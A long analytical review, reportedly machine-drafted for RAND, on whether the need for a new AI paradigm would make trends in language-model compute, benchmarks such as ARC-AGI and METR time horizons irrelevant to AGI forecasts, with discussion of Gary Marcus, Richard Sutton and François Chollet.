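# Would a new AI paradigm make today's trends irrelevant as evidence?

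## How a new paradigm could void today's trends as evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that would match people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, and forecasts of its arrival differ by decades. Many of these forecasts start from trends in large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar systems. Forecasters track the computing power that goes into the models, their test scores and the length of the tasks they can finish on their own, then project these trends forward.

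Extending a line works only while the thing behind it stays much the same. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list this among the limits of the method: it assumes continuity, so it cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of this review for the research organisation RAND; its human researchers directed, checked and revised the text.)

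Many researchers expect AGI to come from a new paradigm, meaning a way of building AI with its own architecture, training signal and source of data. Some have in mind systems that learn how the physical world responds to actions, others algorithms closer to those of the brain, and others systems that learn mostly from their own experience. If they are right, today's trends track a technology that AGI may not use. But the reasons people usually give are too weak to show that these trends are no guide to AGI at all.

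### Language models and what researchers measure on them

Developers train a language model in stages. They start with a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and a huge amount of text. The network takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training procedure compares this output with the actual next token and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it.

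After enough repetitions, this pre-training produces a network that can plausibly continue almost any passage but is not yet a useful assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on narrower material and on people's judgements of its answers. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) describes feedback from thousands of people at this stage. Since 2024, developers have also trained models to work through a problem at length before answering.

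Forecasters are interested in the recipe because its results are regular. *Artificial intelligence for representing and characterizing quantum systems* (2025), a physics review, points out that neither the network design nor the two-stage training was new on its own, but combining them revealed the neural scaling law, in which performance improves predictably as developers add model size, data and computing power. The relation is a power law, so each doubling of an input cuts the model's prediction error by about the same fraction. Sarma and colleagues concede that it is much less clear how prediction error relates to general intelligence.

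Input trends are one of three kinds of evidence about AI systems. They track the computing power, money, researchers and data that go into AI, as well as the price of computing power. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power developers use to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. The transformer, the network design that nearly all language models share, appeared only in 2017, so this trend has already continued through one large change of method.

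METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their capability by estimating a "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes at a given success rate. The longest horizon at an 80 per cent success rate rose from 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 to 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, when METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

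Safety evidence consists of findings about how present systems behave, how far people can understand them and whether training makes them behave well. These findings are less often plotted as trends. AAAI reports that developers can now steer leading systems with principles written in plain English, an idea most researchers would have laughed at five years earlier, but that the methods for doing so tend to be "extremely brittle".

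### The argument and its missing premise

Set out in steps, the case against all this evidence is short.

1. Language models will not reach AGI, however far developers scale them.
2. Something different will.
3. So trends in language models are no evidence about AGI: about when it will arrive, what it will be able to do or how safe it will be.

Even if language models fall short and another method succeeds, it does not follow that today's trends are irrelevant as evidence. A data centre built for language models can also train other kinds of network, so its existence bears on how soon a rival method could run at full size. The argument is valid only if we add the premise that trends in language models bear neither on the successor nor on whether a successor is needed.

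Today's trends are evidence about whether language models need a successor at all. People who doubt that language models will reach AGI usually point to things the models cannot do or expect returns to run out, and trends test reasons like these. If someone doubts the models because they lose track of what they are doing in long tasks, METR's series is evidence for or against that doubt. Someone who treats the doubt as settled, and dismisses the trend because of it, has assumed what the trend could have helped to decide.

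A critic can argue that the tests measure the wrong things. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) accepts the scaling laws but denies that higher benchmark scores are evidence that a system meets the structural requirements of general intelligence, because available benchmarks do not cover all of those requirements. This is partly right, because if a system can pass a test without having some ability, passing does not show that it has that ability. But incomplete coverage is a reason to discount the scores, and they would be no evidence at all only if the requirements that the tests cover were unrelated to the ones they miss. The objection also does not apply to trends in inputs, such as the number of chips, because nobody uses them as tests of intelligence.

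In popular debate, the argument often reaches a different conclusion. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, reports it as the claim that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far off to worry about. Rejecting today's trends as evidence removes a reason to expect AGI soon, but it doesn't provide a reason to expect it late. That requires a separate estimate of how long new paradigms take. Alexander's own estimate is a one-in-four chance of a sufficiently large one within three to five years.

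People who agree that AGI needs a new paradigm can still disagree about how much today's trends matter as evidence. The strongest view is that the trends are irrelevant, so a forecaster should hold the same opinion about AGI whether language models improve quickly or stall. A weaker view is that the trends should still inform a forecast but count for less, because they may concern the wrong technology. A third view is that the trends carry over to the new paradigm. Alexander holds this view, arguing that a new method would most likely start where language models stop and then progress at a similar rate. One person can also give different answers for different kinds of evidence. For example, someone could coherently think that computing power carries over, that benchmark scores are half as informative as they seem, and that most safety findings will have to be made again from scratch.

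### A forecast with two branches

A little probability makes the size of the discount visible. Let p be the chance that the present approach suffices for AGI. Let F(t) be the probability of AGI by some date t if it does suffice, and G(t) the probability of AGI by the same date if it does not. Then

P(AGI by t) = p·F(t) + (1 − p)·G(t)

Someone who leans towards the critics might set p, the probability that the present approach works, at 0.4. This person puts the probability of AGI by the date in question at 0.6 if the approach works (F) and 0.15 if it fails (G). The total is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.33. The table shows the effect on each term in turn if language models then improve faster than expected. All the numbers are illustrative.

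| What the faster trends change | p | F(t) | G(t) | P(AGI by t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| F | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| F and p | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.475 |
| F, p and G | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.525 |

Raising F by 0.2 adds only 0.08 to the total, because F is discounted by the 0.4 weight of the branch in which it matters. The rise in p adds another 0.065, because it moves a tenth of the total weight from a branch valued at 0.15 to one valued at 0.8. The last row covers the possibility that the same boom also brings the successor closer, by paying for chips and drawing people into the field.

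For a firmer sceptic, with p at 0.1 and the other starting values the same, the total is 0.195, and raising F to 0.8 lifts it only to 0.215. This person can fairly say that each impressive new model hardly matters. But if the same results also move p from 0.1 to 0.15, the total rises to about 0.25, a larger increase than the first. So how fast language models improve should move a sceptic less than any sign that they are doing what the sceptic thought they could not.

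The trends would have no effect only if p were zero and stayed zero whatever language models went on to do, and if G were the same with or without the computing power, money and talent that the models attract. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, came close to a p of zero when he told the news agency AFP that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", as Fortune (2025) reported, though the word "just" leaves room for a p above zero. Even if p were zero, G could still change with the resources that language models attract.

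The total could also stay the same if opposing effects happened to cancel. Astral Codex Ten argues that leading companies will not risk new paradigms while scaling language models still produces results, so success with the present method may delay the next one. Suppose that this lowers G from 0.15 to 0.12 for the sceptic with p at 0.1. That takes 0.027 off the total, more than the 0.02 that the higher F adds. The sceptic could then consistently treat improvement in language models as evidence that AGI will arrive later than they had expected.

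The value of p depends on where a forecaster draws the boundary of "the present approach". Someone who counts training models to reason at length as part of that approach will set p higher than someone who counts it as new, though the two may expect the same future. Moving the boundary shifts probability from one branch to the other and should not change the total, but in survey answers it does.

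### How many researchers expect a new paradigm

The most often quoted figure comes from a survey that AAAI ran for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Fortune reported that over three-quarters of respondents agreed that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* gave the share as 76 per cent of 475 AI researchers, but described the question as being about scaling up large language models.

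The change of wording matters. "Current approaches" includes more than language models, so some respondents may have been doubting other methods as well. "Scaling up" is also only part of what developers do, so someone who expects AGI from language models plus a few better algorithms could truthfully answer "unlikely". The result therefore does not show that three-quarters of researchers expect AGI to come from something other than a language model.

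It is also unclear who answered the AGI questions. AAAI's survey had 475 respondents. About 20 per cent were students, 67 per cent gave academia as their main affiliation and 19 per cent corporate research, and 53 per cent were in North America. But respondents chose which themes to answer. Slightly over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, 31 per cent those on robots and other embodied AI, and 36 per cent those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If the AGI questions drew similar shares, the 76 per cent is a share of roughly 150 to 260 people who chose the subject themselves. AAAI warns about such self-selection in its chapter on embodied AI.

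None of this makes the doubt a fringe view, but it does make the survey a poor source for p, because "unlikely" can mean 5 per cent or 40. A question about symbolic AI, meaning methods that use explicit rules and logic, gives a better clue to what respondents had in mind. Respondents were asked for the smallest share of such techniques that human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered, 61.8 per cent put it at half or more, but only 24.8 per cent put it at three-quarters or more. Many of them seem to have pictured a mixture that still included learned networks. Francesca Rossi, who led the study, similarly speaks in IBM's *Beyond big models* of "integrating different approaches, not just making models bigger". If the successor is such a mixture, much of what researchers now measure would concern one of its components.

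A more recent panel leans the same way. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI, which commissions an expert assessment every five years, published its third report in November 2026. Constantin (2026) writes in *Stanford AI100 report* that the 12 panellists credit scaling with the main advances since 2021 but think it is running short of new high-quality data and has become too expensive. They expect the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Existing developers could adopt all of these without starting over. However, the panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge, also sat on AAAI's panel, and Peter Norvig contributed to both reports, so this panel is not an independent check on AAAI's result.

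*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a forecasting panel that includes top-cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy experts. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, asked members about a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. The institute also asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its published highlights do not include figures for the answers.

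These forecasts are totals that combine both branches. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, but experts with quite different beliefs can arrive at that number, so we can't tell them apart from their dates alone. An expert with p at 0.1, F at 0.65 and G at 0.15 gets 0.20, and so does one with p at 0.25, F at 0.5 and G at 0.1. If language models then speed up enough to add 0.2 to F, the first expert's forecast should rise by two percentage points and the second's by five, before either reconsiders p.

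## Critics of language models: Gary Marcus and Richard Sutton

Gary Marcus and Richard Sutton both deny that language models are the route to AGI, but they disagree about what should replace them. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants developers to combine neural networks with the explicit rules of symbolic AI. Sutton, a computer scientist who invented many of the main techniques of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), wants systems that learn from the results of their own actions. He thinks building in human knowledge is a mistake AI researchers keep repeating. A survey would count both men as sceptics, even though the system Marcus wants could include a language model and the one Sutton wants might reuse little more than today's chips.

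### The failures Marcus listed

Marcus argues in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that neural networks learn well but generalise poorly, while symbolic systems generalise well but do not learn. For example, the equation y = x + 2 works for any value of x, whereas a network that learned addition from examples may fail on unfamiliar sums. Marcus therefore wants "neurosymbolic" systems, which combine a neural network with explicit variables and rules.

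He also thinks that language models have no proper model of the world, meaning a record of what exists, where it is and what happens to it. He tests this with short stories that are easy to complete for anyone who keeps track of the events. In January 2020 he tried some on OpenAI's GPT-2. When a story put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. That August he and his collaborator Ernest Davis reported similar failures in its successor, GPT-3. When someone in a story drank cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." In another story, about a lawyer with stained trousers, GPT-3 had the lawyer go to court in a bathing suit.

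In June 2022, Scott Alexander tried the same prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. He reports in *My Bet* that it correctly answered five to seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly the answers are graded, and 4.5 of the six that the original GPT-3 had failed. He predicted that larger but otherwise similar models would continue to eliminate such mistakes. He concluded only that failures that disappear within a year or two are poor evidence of a permanent defect, not that Marcus was wrong about intelligence.

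Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, accepted that any given answer was now more likely to be right but saw "zero qualitative change". His examples were samples from broad kinds of problem, such as physical and social reasoning, which he thought remained unsolved. Davis added the sound statistical objection that Alexander had retested only the questions the old model got wrong, so he could not have detected any that the new one had started to get wrong. A model that answers each of 100 questions correctly half the time, at random, will fail about 50. If someone retests it on those 50, it will get about 25 right without having improved. When Davis ran the full set of GPT-3 questions, he found a much smaller gain and some new failures.

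*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that GPT-4 then answered all 15 of the prompts in Alexander's post. Lucky retries can't plausibly explain a perfect score. The prompts were online by then and may have been in GPT-4's training data, although one commenter reworded a couple and saw no drop in performance. The result supports Alexander's narrow prediction, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size, because developers had also changed how they trained the models. It also doesn't settle Marcus's claim about kinds of problem. Another commenter pointed out that if a kind of problem stays hard, someone should be able to build a benchmark that successive models keep failing. The ARC-AGI puzzles are one attempt to build such a benchmark.

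### What the two men disagreed about

The examples reflected a disagreement between Marcus and Alexander about where a model of the world comes from. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander suggested that it grows out of pattern-matching as a network gets larger and sees more data. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 per cent right, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-3. He argued that her brain had all the parts an adult's has but did the same things less well. One child is weak evidence about brains, and Alexander said he was close to 50-50 on the theory, but he objected that Marcus treated the question as nearly closed.

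Alexander then gave a 40 per cent chance that AGI, when it came, would involve no further paradigm shift, only minimal additions such as sensors and room for longer inputs. Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, put the chance that a shift was needed at 90 per cent. In the two-branch forecast above, p is therefore 0.4 for Alexander and 0.1 for Marcus. They disagreed more about symbols, which Marcus thought were 80 per cent likely to be part of the answer and Alexander thought were 34 per cent likely.

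Alexander also gave a 90 per cent chance that AGI would descend in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3. Marcus would not bet against this. He wrote that if AGI turned out to be half language model and half symbolic system, supporters of both could claim it. So someone can be 90 per cent sure that a new paradigm is needed and still expect language models to supply a large part of it.

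### The bets

Marcus has bet, or offered to bet, on both dates and methods. In 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not exist by 2029. The stake had reached $500,000 by the time Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) published *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Musk later guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, and Marcus offered to bet against that too in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. His most detailed bet is with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI when the two set out the bet in December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*

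| Other party | Marcus loses if | Stake | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk (offer) | AGI exists by 2029 | $500,000 | Deadline ahead; Musk did not reply to the original offer |
| Alexander | AGI arrives with no further paradigm shift, or without a neurosymbolic one (two bets) | None named | Open until AGI arrives |
| Musk (offer) | AI is smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | $10 million, after an investor offered to raise it | Deadline passed |
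| Brundage | AI can do 8 of 10 listed tasks by the end of 2027 | Marcus's $2,000 against $20,000 | Open |

Marcus seems to have been right that AGI would not arrive by the 2025 deadline. Even Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who say that AGI is here, date its arrival to the release of GPT-6 Astra in 2026. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition of AGI or a test for it.

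The bet with Brundage gets round this problem by listing tasks. AI must be able to:

- follow a new film
- answer questions about a new novel
- write obituaries without inventing facts
- master the basics of a new video game within hours
- write legal briefs without inventing cases
- produce 10,000 lines of bug-free code
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre discoveries
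- translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The judges may allow some tailoring to each task, costing roughly $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work. Brundage needs eight successes, so even if AI manages all seven other tasks, it must still produce a prize-calibre book, screenplay or discovery with "little or no human involvement". That wording could decide the bet. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months.

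At odds of ten to one, Brundage would need about a 91 per cent chance of winning for the bet to be fair to him. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17 per cent chance in January 2025, but that forecast is now nearly two years old.

Only the bets with Alexander concern how AGI will work. If a neurosymbolic system did eight of Brundage's tasks, Marcus would lose $2,000 even though the result would support his theory. The other bets therefore test his expectations about dates far better than his claim that AI needs a new paradigm.

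### Does a language model that runs code count as new?

Marcus now thinks part of the shift has happened, and writes in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that "the paradigm has changed." His example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in which a language model writes code, runs it and works from the results. After its source code leaked, Marcus found a 3,167-line conventional program with 486 branch points at its centre. He calls this classical symbolic AI, and says the same of any system that calls code, because the code then does an important part of the work.

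The core of Claude Code is still a language model, which interprets the request, writes the code and responds to the errors. The program around it would be of little use without it. The leak can't establish Marcus's claim that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic and not because of scaling. Testing that would require running the same program around an older model, and the new model without the program, and comparing the results. Surrounding software can matter a great deal. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles through a standard interface and 99.9 per cent through one that preserved its reasoning between requests. But that change improved the model's memory of its own work and didn't add symbolic rules.

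Marcus had already used this generous definition in 2022, when he wrote that he would count it as a paradigm shift if language models became one component of a larger architecture, for instance one with a memory for symbolic statements. But Alexander's prediction of no further shift made an exception for "actuators", the parts through which a system acts. Alexander could call a tool that runs code an actuator, while Marcus calls it symbolic AI, so both could claim to have won if AGI turned out to be a descendant of Claude Code.

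For a forecaster, whether Claude Code is called a new paradigm matters less than what happened to the trends. Claude Code came from an existing developer, contains a language model, and is built to do the kind of software tasks METR uses. If it is a new paradigm, it is an absorbed shift, meaning a change of method that existing developers adopt and that leaves the measured trends usable, perhaps with a new slope. After a paradigm break, by contrast, measurements on the old systems would no longer predict the new ones. Marcus's own example is therefore evidence against inferring "today's trends are irrelevant" from "AI needs a new paradigm". If Claude Code does not count as new, it is no longer evidence against that inference, but Marcus also can't use it as evidence that the shift has begun.

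The Riemann proof raises the same problem. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. Marcus gives much of the credit to Lean, which he classes as symbolic AI, and to its library of over two million lines of existing mathematics. He doubts that the success will generalise, because biology and business have nothing comparable, and likens it to the chess computer Deep Blue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, who is more alarmed. He expects the methods to work for anything that can be definitely tested, including the improvement of AI itself. Both men tie the success to checking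 but disagree about how much else can be checked as definitely, and whether a system is neurosymbolic has no bearing on that disagreement.

### Sutton's alternative

Adding tools to a language model, however many, would not answer Sutton's objection. He told Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* that a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, not what will happen if it acts. In his view, it has no goal in the world, so nothing makes one response right and another wrong, and it does not change if events turn out differently from its forecast.

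Patel countered that predicting the next token and adjusting to the error is exactly this kind of learning. Sutton replied that the token is the model's own action, not the world's response to it. His objection is somewhat overstated for pre-training, since text also records what happened next, such as the answer to a question or the result of an experiment. It is stronger for models after release, because their weights, the adjustable numbers in the network, stay fixed however long people use them.

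Sutton proposes a system, or "agent", that continually senses, acts and receives rewards. Its four learned parts work together in a loop.

1. Perception turns the latest sensations into an estimate of the agent's present situation.
2. A policy chooses an action for that situation.
3. The world responds with new sensations and perhaps a reward. In chess the reward comes from winning, and for a squirrel it might come from finding nuts.
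4. A value function estimates how well things will go from here, and changes in that estimate adjust the policy.
5. A transition model learns what each action leads to, so that the agent can plan by trying out actions in the model first.

The fourth step lets an agent learn from a reward that is still far off. Sutton's method for this, temporal-difference learning, compares successive estimates. In its simplest form the error is

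δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the estimated value of the old situation, V(s′) that of the new one, and r any reward received in between. Suppose a chess player captures a piece and its estimated chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The capture itself earns no reward, so r is 0 and δ is 0.1. That positive error strengthens the move at once, long before the game ends.

The loop has no separate training phase, because Sutton thinks the world is too big for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance. A new employee, for example, has to learn how a particular company works and what its clients want. But a neural network trained on one new example after another tends to lose what it knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to solve it. They describe two remedies in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton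 and Khurram Javed*. Each weight gets its own learned rate of change, so that most weights hardly move when a new example arrives. An algorithm called continual backprop also keeps adding new random units so that the network can still learn.

### Reinforcement learning inside the existing trend

Developers already apply reinforcement learning to language models, so Sutton's view raises the same question of classification. Patel argued to him that a model that wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad must have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton agreed that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but said mathematics is different because it is computation with known rules, whereas an agent has to learn how the physical world behaves. His answer implies that a language model can acquire a goal in his sense wherever developers can score the result. His other two objections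 still apply, that the model starts from human text and that it stops learning on release.

The second of these is also becoming less clear. The programming tool Cursor updates some of its models from what its users do, and Javed accepts this as continual learning. He considers it inefficient because it pools data from thousands of people and can't teach one person's copy something specific. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* also includes the reply that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside it does not, for instance by keeping notes. Javed agrees that some knowledge can be stored outside the weights but insists that the weights must change too. Sutton's reason is that weight changes formed the model's concepts, and he does not want that to happen only once.

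Sutton also thinks it is a mistake to start from a language model. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that methods which rely on human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that make better use of growing computing power. He says language models fit both halves of the lesson, since they use huge amounts of computing but depend on a finite supply of human text. He admits that nothing in principle stops developers from starting with human knowledge and adding experience later, but argues that in practice they get attached to the knowledge. That is a generalisation about researchers' habits, and much weaker than a technical reason why the approach can't work. Sutton's argument also counts against Marcus, because Sutton expects learning to replace the hand-written rules that Marcus favours.

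### What each successor would inherit

Most capability trends would carry over to the neurosymbolic AI Marcus favours if it kept a language model as a component, though progress might come more from the other components than from making the model larger. Trends in computing power are harder to interpret. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus cites an experiment by Timothy Duggan and colleagues in which a hybrid system used almost a hundred times less energy than the system it was compared with. Duggan and colleagues built the hybrid for a particular purpose, so the saving may not extend to general systems. If it did, a forecast of how much computing AGI needs would be far too high, and the data centres now under construction could run many more copies of it.

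Sutton's paradigm would use the same hardware too. He and Javed want a network of a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, and they are counting on efficiency improving a hundredfold in ten years to get there. That implies the network would need 2,000 watts today, so a 100-megawatt data centre could power 50,000 such networks. But Javed does not think anyone could simply add the new algorithms to an existing model. Oak Lab would have to train a new one from scratch, because the network has to learn how to learn along with everything else.

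Today's capability trends would therefore be poor evidence about the new systems. Javed expects results to get worse before they get better, which he thinks is why large companies, tied to their products, will not take this path. If he is right, Alexander is wrong to expect a new method to start roughly where language models stop. The best benchmark scores would not reflect the new systems' progress until they caught up with language models. A better early sign would be how much a system improves on the job, compared with a language model given the same experience. We would also learn less about safety from tests before release, because the system would keep changing afterwards.

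In 2022, Marcus promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a "GPT-10" that was just like GPT-3 but bigger could follow whole novels and films and answer subtle questions about them. His bet with Brundage also includes films and novels. But it is now nearly impossible to hold him to the 2022 promise, because leading developers also use reinforcement learning and tools. A model that passed would not be just a bigger GPT-3, and Marcus could credit the additions for its success.

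Sutton made no such promise to Patel or Sequoia Capital. He admits that the success of neural networks at language surprised him, but he estimates that language is a fifth or a quarter of intelligence. His argument does imply a test. His case for starting again would lose most of its force if a system built on an existing language model worked for one employer for a year, learned the job from its own successes and mistakes, and kept its older skills without anyone retraining it. It would be good evidence of a paradigm break if Oak Lab trained a network from scratch that began far behind the language models at such work and then overtook them.

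## ARC-AGI: tests built to show what language models lack

A doubt about language models is easier to settle if the doubter builds a test for it. François Chollet, an AI researcher, did this in 2019 with a set of visual puzzles that people find easy and that memorised text should not help anyone solve. He and Mike Knoop later founded ARC Prize, which runs competitions on the puzzles and publishes the scores of new models. The series, called ARC-AGI, now has three versions. Language models did badly on each version at first. The best now score above 95 per cent on all three, though the score on the newest depends heavily on how much the model is allowed to remember.

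### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet says a system has skill if it does a task well, but is intelligent only to the extent that it acquires new skills efficiently, with little practice and little relevant prior knowledge. He compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building roads to new places, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*.

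By this definition, a test score means little until we know how the test-taker prepared. Two students with the same mark in French are not equally gifted if one of them grew up in Paris. A language model has read far more than any person, so its good answers to familiar questions don't show whether it learns efficiently. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) accordingly defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

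In Chollet's early account, a language model is a huge store of small programs absorbed from its training data. Given a prompt, it retrieves and applies the program that fits best. It can also blend stored programs, so it can handle variations on things it has seen. But if a task needs a program that isn't in the store, the model can't write one, and making the model bigger only enlarges the store. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*).

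Chollet wanted a system that writes new programs instead. A neural network would suggest promising pieces, and a symbolic search would assemble them into a program for each problem. The system would save useful pieces in a library for later problems. He has founded a laboratory, Ndea, to build this.

### Grids and games

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 consists of several pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, and one unpaired grid. The test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to the unpaired grid. For example, the first grids might show green outlines on a black background, some closed and some with gaps, and the second grids might show the same outlines with the closed ones filled in yellow. The test-taker would then fill in only the closed outlines in the unpaired grid.

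Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that the puzzles assume only what children typically know by the age of four, such as what an object is and how to count. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, still uses grids but combines several rules in one puzzle. People take about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in the previous version. ARC Prize included only puzzles that at least two untrained people had solved.

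ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has a few controls, but isn't told what they do or how to win. In one game, described in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, one control turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player wins by using both to reproduce a pattern shown in the top left corner. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had learned what the first control did by its fourth move and had seen the paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two observations and scored zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mistook the game for a sand simulation or a colour-filling game that it knew from its training data.

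The score depends on how many moves a player needs. If a typical successful person completes a level in h moves and the model takes a, the model's score for that level is

(h / a)²

up to a cap slightly above 1. A model that takes twice as many moves as the person gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. Thinking is free, because only moves that affect the game count. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of moves, when the level would be worth only 4 per cent anyway.

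These rules make progress look more sudden than it is. If a model goes from taking three times as many moves as a person to taking the same number, its score rises from 11 per cent to 100. A model with partial understanding can also score near zero.

### The scores

The table shows how OpenAI's models, and a few others, have done on each version.

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
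| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with more computing power |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | o3 | About 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best of four leading models | 0.5% (standard setup) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (standard) |
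| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% (standard) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (standard), 99.9% (provider's) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% (standard), 100% (provider's) |

ARC Prize's *Results* now lists models from Google and Anthropic, as well as OpenAI, above 97 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, but it gives one figure per model and mixes the two setups. The standard score for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, which quotes ARC Prize. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 79 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup, which is higher than the score for Astra, the model with the perfect score.

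### What the model may remember

The two setups differ in what a model can carry forward from one move to the next. In the standard setup, the only reasoning it keeps is what it chooses to write in its notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in this setup GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the model lost the oldest part too.

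In the provider's setup, the model keeps its reasoning, and when the conversation gets too long, the system summarises it instead of cutting off the beginning. OpenAI uses both features in its own products. The two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, many reports compared its 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two figures came from different setups, and that the fair comparison is 62.7 per cent with 7.8. On the provider's setup, the only figure for the older model is an estimate of around 30 per cent, which the Hacker News commenter intenex quotes from the scorecard. The score therefore rose roughly eightfold on one setup and more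 than threefold on the other in about two months, which memory alone can't explain.

However, memory accounted for much of the apparent gap between models and people. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the provider's setup with reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7 per cent on the standard setup at maximum effort. People playing these games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the provider's setup matches the human test more closely. ARC Prize defends the standard setup as a common way to compare models, and believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes.

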